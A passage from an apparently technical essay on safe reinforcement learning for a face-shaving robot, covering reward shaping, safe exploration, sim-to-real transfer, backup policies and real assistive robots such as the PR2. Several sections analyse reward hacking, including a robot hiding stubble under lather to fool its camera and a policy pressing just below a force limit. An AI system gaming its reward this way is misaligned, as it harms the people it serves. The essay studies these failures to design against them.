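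In a shave, the consequences could be much worse. Suppose γ = 1, Φ = −h and the blade starts 30 mm from the face. After a good shave, the robot withdraws the blade to 30 mm and the session ends. If a sensor detects a cut, an emergency stop ends the session. The robot gets 1 from the task reward for a good shave and nothing from the shaping, since the blade finishes where it started. If it goes straight to the face and cuts it, it gets nothing from the task reward but slightly more than 30 from the shaping. The best policy is therefore to cut the man immediately, because the emergency stop ends the session before the robot can lose the shaping reward by withdrawing the blade.

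Grześ had earlier proposed giving no shaping reward on the final step. In the 2017 paper he explains that this fails because the states just before the end can also differ in potential, so the problem only moves back one step. The correct fix is to set the potential to zero in whatever state the session stops. The total shaping reward is then −Φ(s₀) for every session. In the example, that is 30 for both the good shave and the cut, so the good shave has the higher total reward because of the 1 it gets from the task.

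The repair takes one line of code, but the designer has to apply it to every way a session can end, including time limits, sensor faults and the customer getting up. A state where one session ends can keep its usual potential in sessions that continue past it.

### Extensions from 2024 to 2026

Recent work tries to extend the guarantee to rewards that the 1999 theorem does not cover. Much of it concerns intrinsic motivation, which is extra reward for exploring, such as reaching states the agent could not predict. These rewards can distract an agent as badly as the soccer ball did. In one well-known experiment, an agent rewarded for surprise got stuck watching a screen of random flashing images.

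*Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) converts such a reward into a safe form by giving it as usual during an episode and subtracting the total, adjusted for the discount, on the last step. The proof requires that none of the added rewards depend on the agent's future actions. With γ = 1, a shaving robot that received the closeness reward for 199 strokes at a depth of 1 mm would accumulate 199 and lose all of it on the 200th. In two small simulated worlds, the conversion kept agents from settling on an inferior policy and could also speed up training. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation*, by largely the same group, generalises the method so that each deduction can come after a set delay instead of at the end of the episode.

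The same work allows the potential to depend on almost anything recorded so far, including a sensor reading. This partly answers the earlier worry about a robot that hides stubble under lather. If the camera reading is used only as a potential, and the potential is zero at the end, the robot eventually loses any reward it gained from the false reading. But if the task reward relies on the same camera, the robot can still increase its reward by hiding stubble.

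Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that these conversions can make learning harder. They tested them in Montezuma's Revenge, a video game in which reward is so rare that agents need some incentive to explore. None of the guaranteed methods did better than the unconverted exploration reward. Their new method, ADOPS, did better than both the guaranteed methods and the unconverted reward. It changes the extra reward only when that reward would alter which action the agent should prefer. The ideal version uses the true values of the best actions, but these are unknown during training, so the working version relies on the agent's own estimates. A shaving robot that has rarely cut anyone has little basis for estimating how bad a cut is, so the safeguard would be weakest for actions that could cut someone, where it is most needed.

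In *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping*, Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues (2025) avoid having to design a potential by using the agent's current estimate of each state's value, multiplied by a scale η and updated as the agent learns. They prove that learning converges for an agent that keeps its values in a table, provided η lies between −1 and (1 − γ)/(1 + γ). The upper limit is about 0.005 at a discount factor γ of 0.99, and it never exceeds 1 at any discount factor. Tests on 40 Atari games suggest that the method can speed up learning, but the best overall results came at η ≈ 2, well outside the proven range. The comparison for individual games also favours the new method, because it uses the best of six non-zero scales for each game.

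*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) compares twelve families of methods in which the extra reward changes during training. According to the review, it is still unresolved how the speed of that change relates to how stably the agent learns. For a robot near a person's skin, a fixed potential has the obvious advantage that someone can inspect it in advance.

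### Closeness as a means

Ng, Harada and Russell suggested that the ideal potential is the value of each state, meaning the total reward the best policy would collect from there. Parr shows that this works well because it makes the shaped value of every state zero. Learning programs usually start with all their estimates at zero, so they begin with the right estimates. Nobody knows the state values in advance, but a designer can approximate them. While the blade is above the skin, its closeness to the skin is a fair approximation, because a blade at 1 mm is nearer to a finished stroke than a blade at 3 mm.

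A state's value makes a good potential but can be a terrible reward. In the three-state world of Marklund and colleagues, a reward of 5 in the second state, which was only a means of reaching the third, kept the agent from going on to the 100 there. The designer could instead keep the second state's true reward of −1 and give that state a potential of 5, with γ = 1. The agent then gains an extra 5 on entering, nothing extra for staying, and loses 5 on leaving. Staying now earns −1 per step, while a full circuit earns 99, so the agent moves on. The potential still expresses the designer's opinion that the second state is worth reaching, but without rewarding the agent for remaining in it.

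Marklund and colleagues call the mistake conflation of reward and value, and they define it precisely. A reward r̂ conflates the true reward r with the value V to degree β if, after shifting and rescaling, it equals

(1 − β)r + βV

for some β above 0 and up to 1. They prove that in their world any fixed degree of conflation, however slight, produces the worst possible policy once the final reward is large enough and the wait long enough. Shaving meets both of the conditions under which they expect similar trouble elsewhere. A finished shave comes once in 200 strokes, while the robot can hold the blade near the skin at any moment, and the longer it does so, the more chances the man has to move into the edge.

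The same mistake can arise even when no one writes a shaping reward. Marklund and colleagues describe agents that played Montezuma's Revenge with a reward learned from human feedback. To finish the level, an agent has to climb a ladder and get a key. The learned reward was high near the top of the ladder, presumably because an agent there was likely to succeed, and the agents stayed on the top rung.

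They also prove a version of this for the standard method of learning a reward from people's choices. If people compare single moves and choose according to where each move is likely to lead, then with unlimited data the method recovers the value of each state, up to a constant, and treats it as the reward. Someone who compares two clips of a shaving robot may well prefer the one with the blade nearer the skin, because a close shave seems more likely to follow. The method would then reward the robot for being near the skin, even though the person only wanted the shave.

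## Harm during learning

The shaping theorem concerns the policy that training should end with, but a robot that practises on people can cut many of them before it learns a policy that rarely cuts anyone. In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) call this the problem of safe exploration, which is how to build agents that respect safety constraints during initial learning as well as in normal operation.

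### Random strokes near the skin

Take the robot that loses 1,000 in reward for each cut. Its best height is 0.41 mm, where one shave in 215 includes a cut. Suppose it has already found this height but is still exploring, so it adds a random amount to its aim on every stroke, with a standard deviation of 0.2 mm. The skin still moves with a standard deviation of 0.1 mm. Independent variations add by their squares, so the total is

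√(0.1² + 0.2²) ≈ 0.224 mm

The reward and the height the robot aims for have not changed, but the skin is now only 1.82 standard deviations below the blade, down from 4.07 (using the unrounded height, 0.407 mm). About 3.4% of strokes cut the skin. The average shave has seven cuts, and only about one shave in a thousand has none.

This robot aims for the height that would be best without the noise. Some learning methods, including REINFORCE, instead evaluate a height by the results of the noisy strokes. With the larger spread, the best height under the earlier formula is about 0.87 mm, and about one shave in 90 at that height has a cut. But a robot using such a method has to learn this height by cutting people, and it cannot give a close shave until the designer reduces the noise.

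Shaping makes exploration more dangerous because it brings the robot close to the skin early, so more of its practice happens where a random action can hurt someone. At 2 mm from the skin, noise of this size is harmless because contact is almost nine standard deviations away. At 1 mm it causes a cut about once in 260,000 strokes, and at 0.41 mm about once in 29. Shaping also shortens training, so the total number of cuts could rise or fall.

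Exploration that ignores the current aim is worse. Suppose one stroke in ten is aimed at a height chosen uniformly at random between −1 and 3 mm. A quarter of these strokes are then aimed below the skin, which gives about five cuts per shave. Forbidding negative aims reduces the number of cuts, but the random strokes alone still cause about one every four shaves because the skin moves.

Practising safe strokes does not teach the robot to avoid cuts. Gu, Kshirsagar and colleagues (2023) note in *A Human-Centered Safe Robot Reinforcement Learning Framework with Interactive Behaviors* that a robot using model-free learning, which does not predict the results of its actions, can avoid a destructive action only after trying it or a similar one. For a shaving robot, the similar actions are misleading because every stroke from 2 mm down to 0.1 mm above the skin has taught it that lower is better.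 A program that extrapolates from those strokes will expect a stroke 0.1 mm below the skin to be better still.

One cut may not be enough to correct this. In *Bresa*, Zhang, Solak and Ajoudani (2025) trained a program to estimate the risk of each action in a simulated navigation task. Before the main training, they gave it 100,000 recorded movements, 5,000 of which ended in an obstacle. They discarded safe movements to keep the share of collisions at 5% or more, because otherwise the data had too few collisions for the program to learn what was unsafe. If a shaving robot needed as many examples, nobody could collect them by letting it cut customers.

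### Simulation and dummies

The robot can make its mistakes in simulation, where they injure no one, but a real face behaves differently from the simulated one it learned to shave. Roboticists call this the sim-to-real gap. *UniBYD (2025)*, a method for teaching robot hands to manipulate objects, succeeded more than 95% of the time in simulation but only 62% on average on the real robot.

Contact makes the gap between simulation and reality harder to close. *Safe Learning for Contact-Rich Robot Tasks* (Zhang, Dai and colleagues, 2025) surveys tasks that need sustained contact in which motion and force depend on each other, such as polishing, cutting vegetables or massaging a person. Shaving is such a task. The equations that govern these tasks change abruptly when a tool goes from free motion to impact, sticking or sliding, so a simulator that is accurate while the blade is in the air can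 be wrong once the blade catches a hair. The survey also reports a shortage of detailed data on contact failures and near misses, which a designer would need to correct the simulator.

A common way to prepare for the gap between simulation and reality is domain randomization, which trains the robot in many versions of the simulator with different physical properties. *SPiDR* (As, Qu et al., 2025) tested this with a remote-controlled race car and a four-legged robot, training each policy only in simulation. Policies trained with domain randomization stayed within the safety limit in simulation but far exceeded it on both real machines.

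One reason is that the limit applied to an average over the simulated versions. Suppose the shaving robot trains on ten equally common faces and may cut on at most one stroke in 400. Nine of the faces move as before, and the tenth moves twice as much, with a standard deviation of 0.2 mm. At 0.41 mm the robot averages about one cut in 470 strokes, which meets the limit, but it cuts the tenth man in almost every shave.

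As and colleagues' method runs several versions of the simulator side by side and raises the safety cost of any action for which their predictions differ. The robot learns to avoid situations that the simulators cannot predict reliably. With this method, both machines stayed within the limit across five trials with the car and ten with the four-legged robot. Another method designed to cope with simulator errors, used with its default settings, completed 12% of its trials with the four-legged robot, and the robot fell in the rest.

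The extra caution had little downside in these tests. The four-legged robot lost about as much performance in the move to hardware as it did with ordinary domain randomization, and the car did better because it drove more slowly and stopped overshooting its target. But agreement between simulators is only useful if at least one of them resembles reality. If none of the virtual faces swallows, the simulations will all wrongly show that the throat is safe.

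Practice on a dummy head replaces the simulated blade and skin with real materials. It can also give the robot a reliable penalty, since a dummy can have sensors under its skin that register every cut. But a dummy doesn't swallow, talk or flinch unless someone builds it to. Suppose the robot learns to aim at 0.41 mm on a dummy that moves with a standard deviation of 0.1 mm, then shaves a man who moves twice as much. The skin is now only 2.04 standard deviations below the blade, and about 2.1% of strokes cut. The chance of at least one cut in the shave is

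1 − (1 − 0.021)²⁰⁰ ≈ 98.5%

Doubling the movement has made cuts about 900 times as common, even though the robot is no longer exploring. Leike and colleagues treat this as a separate problem called distributional shift, in which an agent has to work in conditions unlike those it trained in.

A better dummy could move more than most customers do. A robot trained on a dummy whose movement had a standard deviation of 0.2 mm would aim at about 0.78 mm and cut the skin in about one shave in 100. That is much safer for the restless man but leaves everyone with nearly four times the stubble that the task reward allows.

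### Starting from demonstrations

A robot can also begin by copying a person. A barber could guide its arm through a few dozen shaves, giving it a reasonable policy before it tries anything of its own. This avoids the clumsiest stage of learning. However, a good barber almost never cuts anyone, so the demonstrations don't show the robot which strokes are dangerous. When it later explores to improve on the barber, it still risks cutting someone to find out.

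Li, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Failure-Aware RL*, deal with this by demonstrating failures too. They used a real robot arm for three tasks: pushing a supposedly fragile object around a wall, pushing an object past an obstacle that a person kept moving, and kicking a ball without letting it leave the field. For each task, a person spent 30 to 60 minutes steering the arm by remote control through successful attempts, recoveries from near-failures, and failures. From these recordings the researchers trained a policy for the task, a recovery policy, and a program that predicts failures a few steps ahead. The robot then practised for 50 episodes, and whenever the program predicted too high a risk of failure, the recovery policy chose the action instead.

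The new method had an average of 73.1% fewer failures during practice than an ordinary method that also started from demonstrations. Its final return was higher on the moving-obstacle task (385 against 308) and the ball task (639 against 616), but slightly lower on the fragile-object task (364 against 369). Returns varied widely on the first two tasks, so the safest conclusion is that avoiding failures reduced performance little, if at all. During practice, the new method improved on its starting policy by an average of 11.3%. The ordinary method improved by about 15%, but it started lower on every task.

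Reducing failures by 73.1% still leaves more than a quarter of them. In a simulated version of the experiment, the new method had between 879 and 3,393 failed episodes on each of four tasks over a million steps of practice per task. That many failures may be acceptable with objects that someone can pick up or replace. To use the method for shaving, someone would have to record the robot cutting skin, presumably on a dummy, and the accuracy of the predictions would then depend on how closely the dummy resembled a face.

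### A backup policy that takes over

The recovery policy is a backup policy, a cautious policy that takes control when the main one gets too close to danger. For a shaving robot, the backup might lift the blade away from the face. The robot can then explore as long as it has room to retreat. Deciding when to switch is difficult, because a backup that takes over too late cannot prevent the cut.

Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, give a precise rule. Their method, SOOPER, starts with a cautious policy that is already safe and a budget d for the expected total harm in an episode. Before each action, it adds the harm so far, c, to a pessimistic estimate, q, of the harm still to come if the robot takes this action and then hands over to the cautious policy. Leaving out the discount, the robot may take the action only if

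c + q < d

Otherwise, the cautious policy chooses the action. The estimate q includes a penalty wherever the robot's model of the world is uncertain, so the robot hands control to the cautious policy early in unfamiliar situations and does so less often as it gathers data.

Suppose the shaving robot has a budget of 0.01 cuts per shave and has not yet cut the man. If q is 0.004 for a stroke on the cheek, the robot goes ahead. If q is 0.02 for a stroke across the throat, the backup takes over. After a cut, c is 1, so the backup finishes the shave.

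The researchers tested SOOPER on a real remote-controlled car that had to reach a goal behind three tyres without hitting them. The cautious policy came from a simulator, and the car then learned on the track in five runs. It stayed within its safety budget throughout learning and ended with roughly twice the reward of the cautious policy, although that policy was a modest standard to beat.

SOOPER's proof assumes that the cautious policy is safe in the real world, which is hard to establish if the policy comes from a simulator. The budget limits expected harm over a whole episode, so a budget of 0.01 allows an average of one cut per hundred shaves. Wendl and colleagues leave it to future work to extend the method to limits on particular states, such as a rule that the blade must almost never be below the skin.

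If no safe policy exists at the start, the robot can learn its backup alongside the main policy. *RECREG (2026)* does this, and uses its current estimate of which states are safe to decide when to switch to the backup. This protection is least reliable early in training, when the estimate can be wrong and the robot is least skilled. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering (2025)* compares two ways of making this decision in a simulated task. The first used a learned estimate of safety, and greatly reduced violations during training. The second simulated each proposed action followed by the backup's response, allowed the action only if the robot reached a known safe state, and reduced violations to zero. For shaving, the second method would require a simulator that could predict the man's next movement.

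The robot also has to react quickly, because a stroke that is safe when it starts can become dangerous halfway through if the man swallows. Zhang, Solak and Ajoudani designed *Bresa* for this kind of case. Many earlier systems check for danger only when the robot chooses its next action, but *Bresa* keeps checking while the arm moves and can interrupt the movement. A shaving robot would need a similar system, and its arm would also have to withdraw faster than the skin approached.

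A person can act as the backup too, by watching the robot and stopping it. Gu and colleagues think this would take too much labour to be practical for complex real-world tasks. In shaving, the person would also have to notice a movement of a few tenths of a millimetre before the blade met the skin.

### Freezing the policy

The designer can also end training before the robot meets its first customer, switch off the random part of its behaviour and keep the policy fixed. For the first robot in this section, removing the 0.2 mm of exploration noise lowers the share of strokes that cut from 3.4% to 0.0023%, provided that customers move as the faces in training did.

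Freezing does not protect a customer who moves more. The man whose skin moves with a standard deviation of 0.2 mm still has a 98.5% chance of a cut, and he has the same chance at his next visit because the robot no longer learns. A robot that kept learning might eventually raise the blade for him, but only after cutting him several more times.

In simulated tests, *CBF-RL (2025)* trained one policy with a safety filter that corrected its actions. The policy performed well with the filter running but much worse without it, because it had come to depend on the corrections. A designer who freezes a shaving robot's policy after training should therefore keep any backup it practised with, even if the robot rarely seemed to need the backup during training.

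## Sensors and fixed rules versus learned policies in real robots

At least two robots have used a shaver or razor on a person's face. Neither learned to shave by trial and error. A person chose the movements in both cases. One robot also used instrumented control, in which sensors measure force or distance and prewritten rules determine the robot's response. Its main rule was to back away if the shaver pressed too hard. A barber operated the other robot remotely, with touch feedback from the razor. Learned policies have also controlled blades, but on fruit and vegetables.

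### Henry Evans and the PR2

A brainstem stroke left Henry Evans mute and quadriplegic. After long therapy he could move his head and one finger, which was enough to use a computer. In October 2010 he saw the Georgia Tech professor Charlie Kemp on television with the PR2, a two-armed wheeled robot built by Willow Garage. *Robots for Humanity* (Chen, Ciocarlie and colleagues, 2013) recounts that Evans contacted the researchers. He and his wife Jane then helped design and test the system at four workshops in 2011 and 2012.

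Evans first shaved his cheek with the robot in June 2011. According to Georgia Tech's *‘Robots for Humanity’ Helps Man with Quadriplegia Perform Daily Tasks* (2011), he used a head tracker to move the robot's arms directly or to start automatic actions, such as driving up to his wheelchair. Researchers stood by at every session in case something went wrong.

Hawkins, King and colleagues report in *Informing Assistive Robots with Models of Contact Forces from Able-bodied Face Wiping* that Evans nicked and scraped his skin in the first test of the shaving system, and that the recorded forces reached about 25 newtons (N), roughly the weight of 2.5 kg. They then added the rule that the arm backs away from the face when the force exceeds 10 N. In a test of the new version, Evans triggered the rule a few times, learned to stay mostly below the limit, and shaved his cheek and chin without a nick.

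The comparison is between one man's first attempt and a later one, so practice may explain part of the improvement. But the first test shows that human control was not enough to keep Evans safe, since he was choosing the movements when the shaver hurt him.

By 2014 Evans had shaved both sides of his face at home with the robot. *Assistive mobile manipulation for self-care tasks around the head* (Hawkins, Grice and colleagues, 2014) describes the system. The robot drives to the wheelchair, matches a 3D model of Evans's head to what its sensors detect, and brings an electric shaver to a place he has picked from a list, such as "Cheek". Evans adjusts the position in small steps. The robot then mostly holds the shaver still while he moves his head against it, and its other arm holds a mirror. It withdraws the shaver if it detects forces unsuitable for shaving.

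This arrangement removes much of the difficulty that the skin's movement m caused in the earlier calculations, where the robot made the stroke and the man's movement was an error it could not predict. Now the man makes the stroke by moving, and he can stop it himself. *A system for bedside assistance that integrates a robotic bed* describes a similar division of work for wiping, in which the PR2 holds a towel while Evans rubs his face on it.

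The shave took 54 minutes, and Evans found the interface unintuitive. He also found the system comfortable, felt safe and preferred it to a human caregiver.

Grice and Kemp (2019), in *In-home and remote use of robotic body surrogates by people*, let Evans use a later version of the system at home for seven days. He controlled a PR2 through a general web interface with little automation, which gave him more freedom but less help. They padded the metal grippers with foam, covered parts of the arms and base with touch-sensitive fabric, made the arms more yielding and kept their movements slow. Evans shaved his cheeks and jaw well, but he had trouble angling the shaver under his chin and on his neck, and irritated his skin there. Grice and Kemp suggest that a robot that automatically followed the skin's contours could do better. A force limit cannot replace that ability, because a shaver at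 the wrong angle can irritate skin without pressing very hard.

### How hard people press

The 10 N limit came from a pilot study of people shaving themselves, which Hawkins, King and colleagues followed with a fuller study. They gave nine students a handheld tool with a force sensor between the handle and the working end. The four men among them shaved once with an electric shaver after 24 hours without shaving. All nine also wiped talcum powder from the cheek, chin and nose with a damp towel.

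In each stroke, the force rose, stayed near one level and fell again, so the researchers fitted a trapezoid to it and took the flat top as the force the person was aiming for. For shaving, the median target force was 1.89 N, half were between 0.89 and 2.68 N, and the highest was 8.2 N. The medians for wiping were similar, from 1.92 N on the nose to 2.39 N on the cheek. The men made 82 strokes on average, each lasting 1.7 seconds.

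A limit of 10 N therefore leaves room for ordinary shaving and stops the arm well below the 25 N that Evans recorded, though it is still more than five times the median force. The limit is based on measurements from a few healthy men in their early twenties, and the researchers say it is unclear how well the figures apply to other people and tools. They left one participant out of the overall statistics because he wiped with far more force than the other eight. Force varied more among those eight than between each person's strokes, which is a reason to let users adjust the force themselves.

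The right force also depends on the part of the face. The men pressed harder under the chin than on the cheek and jaw. When shaving, they increased the force by an average of 9.8 N per second, more gradually than people did when wiping, perhaps because they were being careful with the shaver. A robot could copy both habits.

None of these figures applies to a bare blade. The shaver had a contact area of about 16 square centimetres, and an electric shaver normally has a guard between its cutters and the skin. A straight razor concentrates the same force on a thin edge, so 10 N could do far more damage.

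### A straight razor with a barber at the controls

John Peter Whitney, a roboticist at Northeastern University, let a robot shave him with a straight razor in 2020. Ackerman explains in *Remotely Operated Robot Takes Straight Razor to Face of Brave Roboticist* that a professional barber, Jesse Cabbage, controlled every movement. Cabbage moved one part of the machine, and water-filled tubes transmitted his movements to a second part that held the razor. The tubes also carried forces back, so he could feel what the razor touched. They practised on Whitney's arm before trying his face.

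If the robot's joints are heavy or have a lot of friction, the operator feels the machine instead of the skin. Whitney told Digital Trends that every joint therefore had to be extremely light and nearly frictionless. Cabbage was surprised by how well he could feel the razor.

In this robot, the barber replaces both the policy and the force limit. He knows from experience how a blade feels before it cuts, so nobody had to express that knowledge as a number. The demonstration shows that a machine can transmit movements delicate enough for a straight razor. But it was a single shave, and Ackerman reports no measured forces, so it is little evidence of how often such a shave would go wrong.

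Whitney did not think a robot was close to doing this alone. Its components would have to tolerate faults, and its perception and planning would have to be good enough. He said that good enough perception and planning require a very accurate model of the problem, a wealth of data and experience, or both, and that for shaving, engineers were "greatly lacking in both". He compared robotic manipulation to self-driving cars when they were still toy cars on closed courses.

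### How instrumented control works

Suppose a robot has to hold an electric shaver against a cheek with a force of 2 N. Its force sensor also measures the weight of the shaver, whose direction relative to the sensor changes as the wrist turns, so the program first subtracts that weight from the reading. Hawkins, King and colleagues found that strain also made their readings drift, so they reset the sensor to zero at the start of every trial.

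The robot then repeats a short cycle many times a second. It measures the force, compares it with the target and moves the shaver slightly in or out. How far it should move depends on how much the force changes with each millimetre. A common model treats the contact as a spring and a damper:

F = k·x + b·v

Here x is how far the spring has compressed, k is its stiffness, v is the speed of compression and b is the damping. The spring resists being pushed in, and the damper resists fast movement in either direction, which stops the spring from bouncing. *A Passivity Based Framework for Safe Physical Human Robot Interaction* (Ding, Baghbahari and Behal, 2022) models the body's surface this way.

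A program can make a robot arm behave like a spring and damper too. It gives the arm a target position, and when something pushes the arm away, the motors push back with the force in the formula. Engineers call this impedance control. The designer chooses k and b, so the same arm can be soft or stiff.

A soft arm with a stiffness of 0.5 N/mm can press with 2 N on a cheek with a stiffness of 1 N/mm if its target position is 6 mm beneath the resting surface of the skin. The skin gives way by 2 mm and the arm stops 4 mm short of the target. The arm and the cheek then act as two springs, pushing against each other with 2 N.

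Now the man moves his head 12 mm toward the shaver. The two springs share the extra compression, and the force settles at 6 N. With a stiff arm of 10 N/mm, the same movement raises the force from 2 N to 12.9 N, above the PR2's limit.

The measured force of 6 N is 4 N above the controller's target force. The soft arm and the cheek together have a stiffness of one third of a newton per millimetre, so the controller should move the target point back by 12 mm. A controller set to correct gradually makes a tenth of the remaining correction at each reading. At 100 readings a second, the error falls below a tenth of its original size after 22 readings, or about a fifth of a second.

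Small corrections protect against a wrong estimate of the skin's stiffness. Suppose the stiff arm makes the whole correction at once, using a stiffness estimate for the cheek, but the shaver has moved to a part of the jaw with a stiffness of 10 N/mm. Each correction then changes the force 5.5 times as much as intended. If the shaver was pressing 1 N too lightly, it now presses 4.5 N too hard, and the next correction lifts it off the face. The soft arm would overshoot by less than half the original error and then settle, because the arm gives way however hard the jaw is.

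The last rule is a threshold of 10 N, above which the robot stops trying to reach its target and withdraws. The force can still rise further before the arm responds. If the head approaches at 100 mm per second and the arm takes 50 milliseconds to react, the springs alone add another 1.7 N with the soft arm and 4.5 N with the stiff one. A designer who wants the force never to exceed 10 N must therefore set the threshold lower.

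Simpler rules can work for less delicate jobs. Ding and colleagues cite a robot for bed baths that kept the force on the body between 1 and 3 N by switching between two responses, without calculating a correction proportional to the error.

### Following skin that the robot cannot see

Ding and colleagues wanted a robot that could follow a body without knowing in advance where its surface was. In the direction that points into the skin, their controller has no spring and no target position. It makes the arm obey

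m·(dv/dt) + b·v = F − F*

where m is now the mass that the arm appears to have, v is its speed away from the person, F is the measured force and F* is the target. With b = 0.1 N·s/mm and a target of 2 N, a shaver in the air settles to a speed of 20 mm per second toward the face. It slows as contact builds up, and stops when the skin pushes back with 2 N. If the force rises to 6 N and stays there, the arm retreats, eventually at 40 mm per second.

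The controller also moves the tool along the surface at a speed the user commands, and uses the twisting force at the wrist to keep the tool flat against the skin. This might help under the chin, which Evans found the hardest part to shave. But the rule moves the tool forward until something pushes back, whether that is a cheek or an eyelid, so a shaving robot would also need something like the PR2's model of the head to keep the tool away from the eyes.

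The method comes with a mathematical guarantee called passivity. A passive robot never gives back more energy through contact than it has received through contact plus what it had stored at the start. A real spring is passive because it returns at most the energy used to compress it, but a spring simulated in software may return more.

Suppose a person pushes a robot arm back by 3 mm against a simulated spring of 1 N/mm, then lets it return. With perfect position readings, the person puts in 4.5 millijoules and gets 4.5 back. If the readings lag behind by half a millimetre of travel, the arm resists too weakly on the way in and pushes too hard on the way out, so the person puts in about 3.1 millijoules and gets back about 5.8. Over many repetitions, this surplus can make the robot shake against the skin.

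Ding and colleagues prove that their controller is passive and reaches the target force, provided that errors in the robot's model of its own arm stay within certain limits. They also tested it in simulation and on a real arm. Such a proof rules out a whole class of dangerous behaviour, which no number of successful trials can do. But passivity doesn't limit the depth of a cut. A compressed spring is passive, and it can still push a sharp edge into skin because nicking someone takes very little energy.

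### Learning to peel with a knife

In these examples, someone has to choose the tool's position, angle and force for the controller. In *How to Peel with a Knife*, Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026) trained policies to make these decisions for a robot arm that peels cucumbers, apples and potatoes. Peeling resembles shaving because the blade has to follow a curved surface at a small, nearly constant depth. However, the robot has never worked on people, so a cut that goes too deep wastes food rather than injuring someone.

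A person first demonstrated single strokes by steering the arm with a SpaceMouse, a desktop controller that a user can push and twist in every direction. The researchers recorded 50 strokes on cucumbers, 150 on apples and 200 on potatoes, and trained a separate policy for each. The policy receives images from two cameras on the wrist and readings from a force sensor, and outputs the knife's next movement.

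The researchers then scored the recorded strokes. They sorted each half-second of peeling into one of six thickness categories, and gave the whole peel a score from 0 to 9 for its appearance. A second program learned to predict the combined score, which served as the reward. To improve the policy, they trained a small network to correct its movements toward those in the better-scoring recordings. Each recorded step counts in proportion to

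e^(βr)

where r is its reward and β controls how strongly the training favours high scores. If β were 2, for example, a step with a reward of 1 would count 2.7 times as much as a step with a reward of 0.5.

This method learns from reward without exploration. The robot learns only from strokes that a person has already guided, so it doesn't try random movements with the knife. That avoids most of the harm during learning described earlier, but it also keeps the policy fairly close to what people have shown the robot. Lin and colleagues suggest later adding reinforcement learning on the real robot, which would reintroduce exploration.

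After the second stage, the policies' success rate rose from 60% to 100% on apple strokes and from 80% to 100% on potato strokes. The average score rose from 3.8 to 7.1 on apples and from 5.9 to 7.3 on potatoes. The cucumber policy had reached 100% success from its 50 demonstrations alone. A stroke counted as a success if it scored above 3 out of 9, so the rise in average score is better evidence of a good peel than the success rate.

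The reward helped only when it included both thickness and appearance. With thickness alone, success fell to 40% on apples and 60% on potatoes, and with appearance alone, it fell to 0% and 60%. All of these rates were below those of the policy with no reward training. Many of the figures come from only five or ten trials, so a difference of 20 percentage points may reflect a single stroke. Still, neither part on its own improved the average score on either food.

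The policies also worked, to varying degrees, on kinds of produce they weren't trained on. The apple policy succeeded on 90% of pear strokes, the potato policy on 80% of daikon radish strokes, and the cucumber policy on 50% of zucchini strokes. The success rate given in the paper's abstract for unfamiliar kinds of produce is over 90%, but these three results average 73%. The policies failed when the researchers made larger changes, such as using the cucumber policy on an apple.

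### Which approach suits a face?

Fixed rules are easier to predict than learned policies. Anyone who knows the PR2's rule can predict what the arm will do when the sensor reads 11 N, whatever the face or the day. Small choices in training can change a learned policy in ways that are hard to foresee. Lin and colleagues' potato policy succeeded in 80% of trials with grey images and in none with colour images, although colour images contain more information. They think grey images force the policy to rely on shape instead of skin texture. This explanation is plausible, but nobody could have worked it out from the program beforehand.

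Learned policies adapt better to shape. Lin and colleagues also built a planner that scanned the surface of the produce with a camera and used the scan to calculate the knife's path. Even with a person correcting the angle of the blade, the planner succeeded on only 20% of cucumber strokes, and it could not work unaided because produce varies too much. Replaying movements that a person had made by guiding the arm by hand never succeeded, even after extensive tuning. The gap is large, although the researchers had less reason to perfect these comparison methods than their own.

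It is hard to say how much of this ability would carry over to a new customer. The robot could do very well if his face differs from the training faces only as much as one cucumber differs from another, but it would fail on half the strokes if the difference is more like that between a zucchini and a cucumber. Fixed rules also have trouble with new faces, since the PR2 needed a 3D model of Evans's head before it could find his cheek.

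Both approaches fail when sensor readings are wrong or incomplete. If a force sensor drifts and reads 3 N too low, a rule meant to withdraw the shaver at 10 N will withdraw it at 13 N. A wrist sensor may also miss the robot's elbow pressing on the person's shoulder. Grice, Killpack and colleagues, in *Whole-arm Tactile Sensing for Beneficial and Acceptable Contact During Robotic Assistance*, list other difficulties near the body, including soft materials, hidden surfaces and movement. Their group covered a PR2 arm and gripper with fabric containing 41 touch sensors to detect contacts that a wrist sensor might miss.

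A learned policy can combine several sensors, so one may partly make up for another. The potato policy still succeeded in 60% of trials without force readings, but in none when it had force readings alone. Cameras would matter even more with a bare razor, since a sharp edge can cut while pressing very lightly. Force would then be a poor measure of the blade's height h, and a 10 N threshold would offer almost no protection.

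The best argument for fixed rules is that they are easy to check. An engineer can push on the shaver with a gauge, see whether the arm withdraws at 10 N, and repeat the test every morning. Checking a learned policy means sampling its behaviour, which takes many trials. Even if it succeeds in ten trials out of ten, its true failure rate could be as high as 26% at the usual 95% confidence level. However, a rule that is easy to check may cover only a small part of the job. The shaver irritated Evans's neck without exceeding the force limit, so testing that limit would not have revealed the problem.

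### Combining them

The peeling robot already combines a learned policy with a fixed rule. The policy issues a command ten times a second, and an impedance controller beneath it applies the fixed rule 500 times a second, so the arm can yield to the surface for 50 cycles between commands. The policy handles the shape of the potato, which is hard to describe in rules, but contact changes too quickly for it and is left to the controller.

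A soft arm alone would not make a learned policy safe on a face, because the arm presses gently only if the policy sets a sensible target point. If the target is 40 mm beneath the skin, the soft arm in the earlier example presses with more than 13 N. A shaving robot would also need a threshold that the policy cannot change, or a filter that corrects the policy's commands before they reach the motors.

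Kemp's group used a related combination without a learned policy. *Haptic Sensing for Assistive Robots* explains that their controller repeatedly chose the movement that would bring the end of the arm closest to its goal while keeping predicted contact forces within set limits. Like the closeness reward, the controller favored getting closer, but it could not exceed those limits to make more progress. After trying a PR2 with touch-sensitive fabric, Evans praised its light touch as a safety feature because the arm barely pushed on him, even at his own command.

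The most promising division of control for a shaving robot would let a learned policy choose the path and angle of each stroke, and perhaps a target force between 1 and 3 N. A fixed controller would hold that force and withdraw at a threshold, and the man could move his head away at any time. Whitney's objection about data would still apply to the learned part, although Lin and colleagues' results suggest that a few hundred good demonstrations can achieve more than he might have expected in 2020.

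Even then, the reward would matter. If it favours a closer shave and has no term for force, a policy that trains under a 10 N limit may learn to press with 9.9 N on every stroke, about five times as hard as the men in the study typically did. That force would never trigger the rule that withdraws the shaver, but it would leave the man's face sore.

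## Rewards that favour safe contact over closest contact

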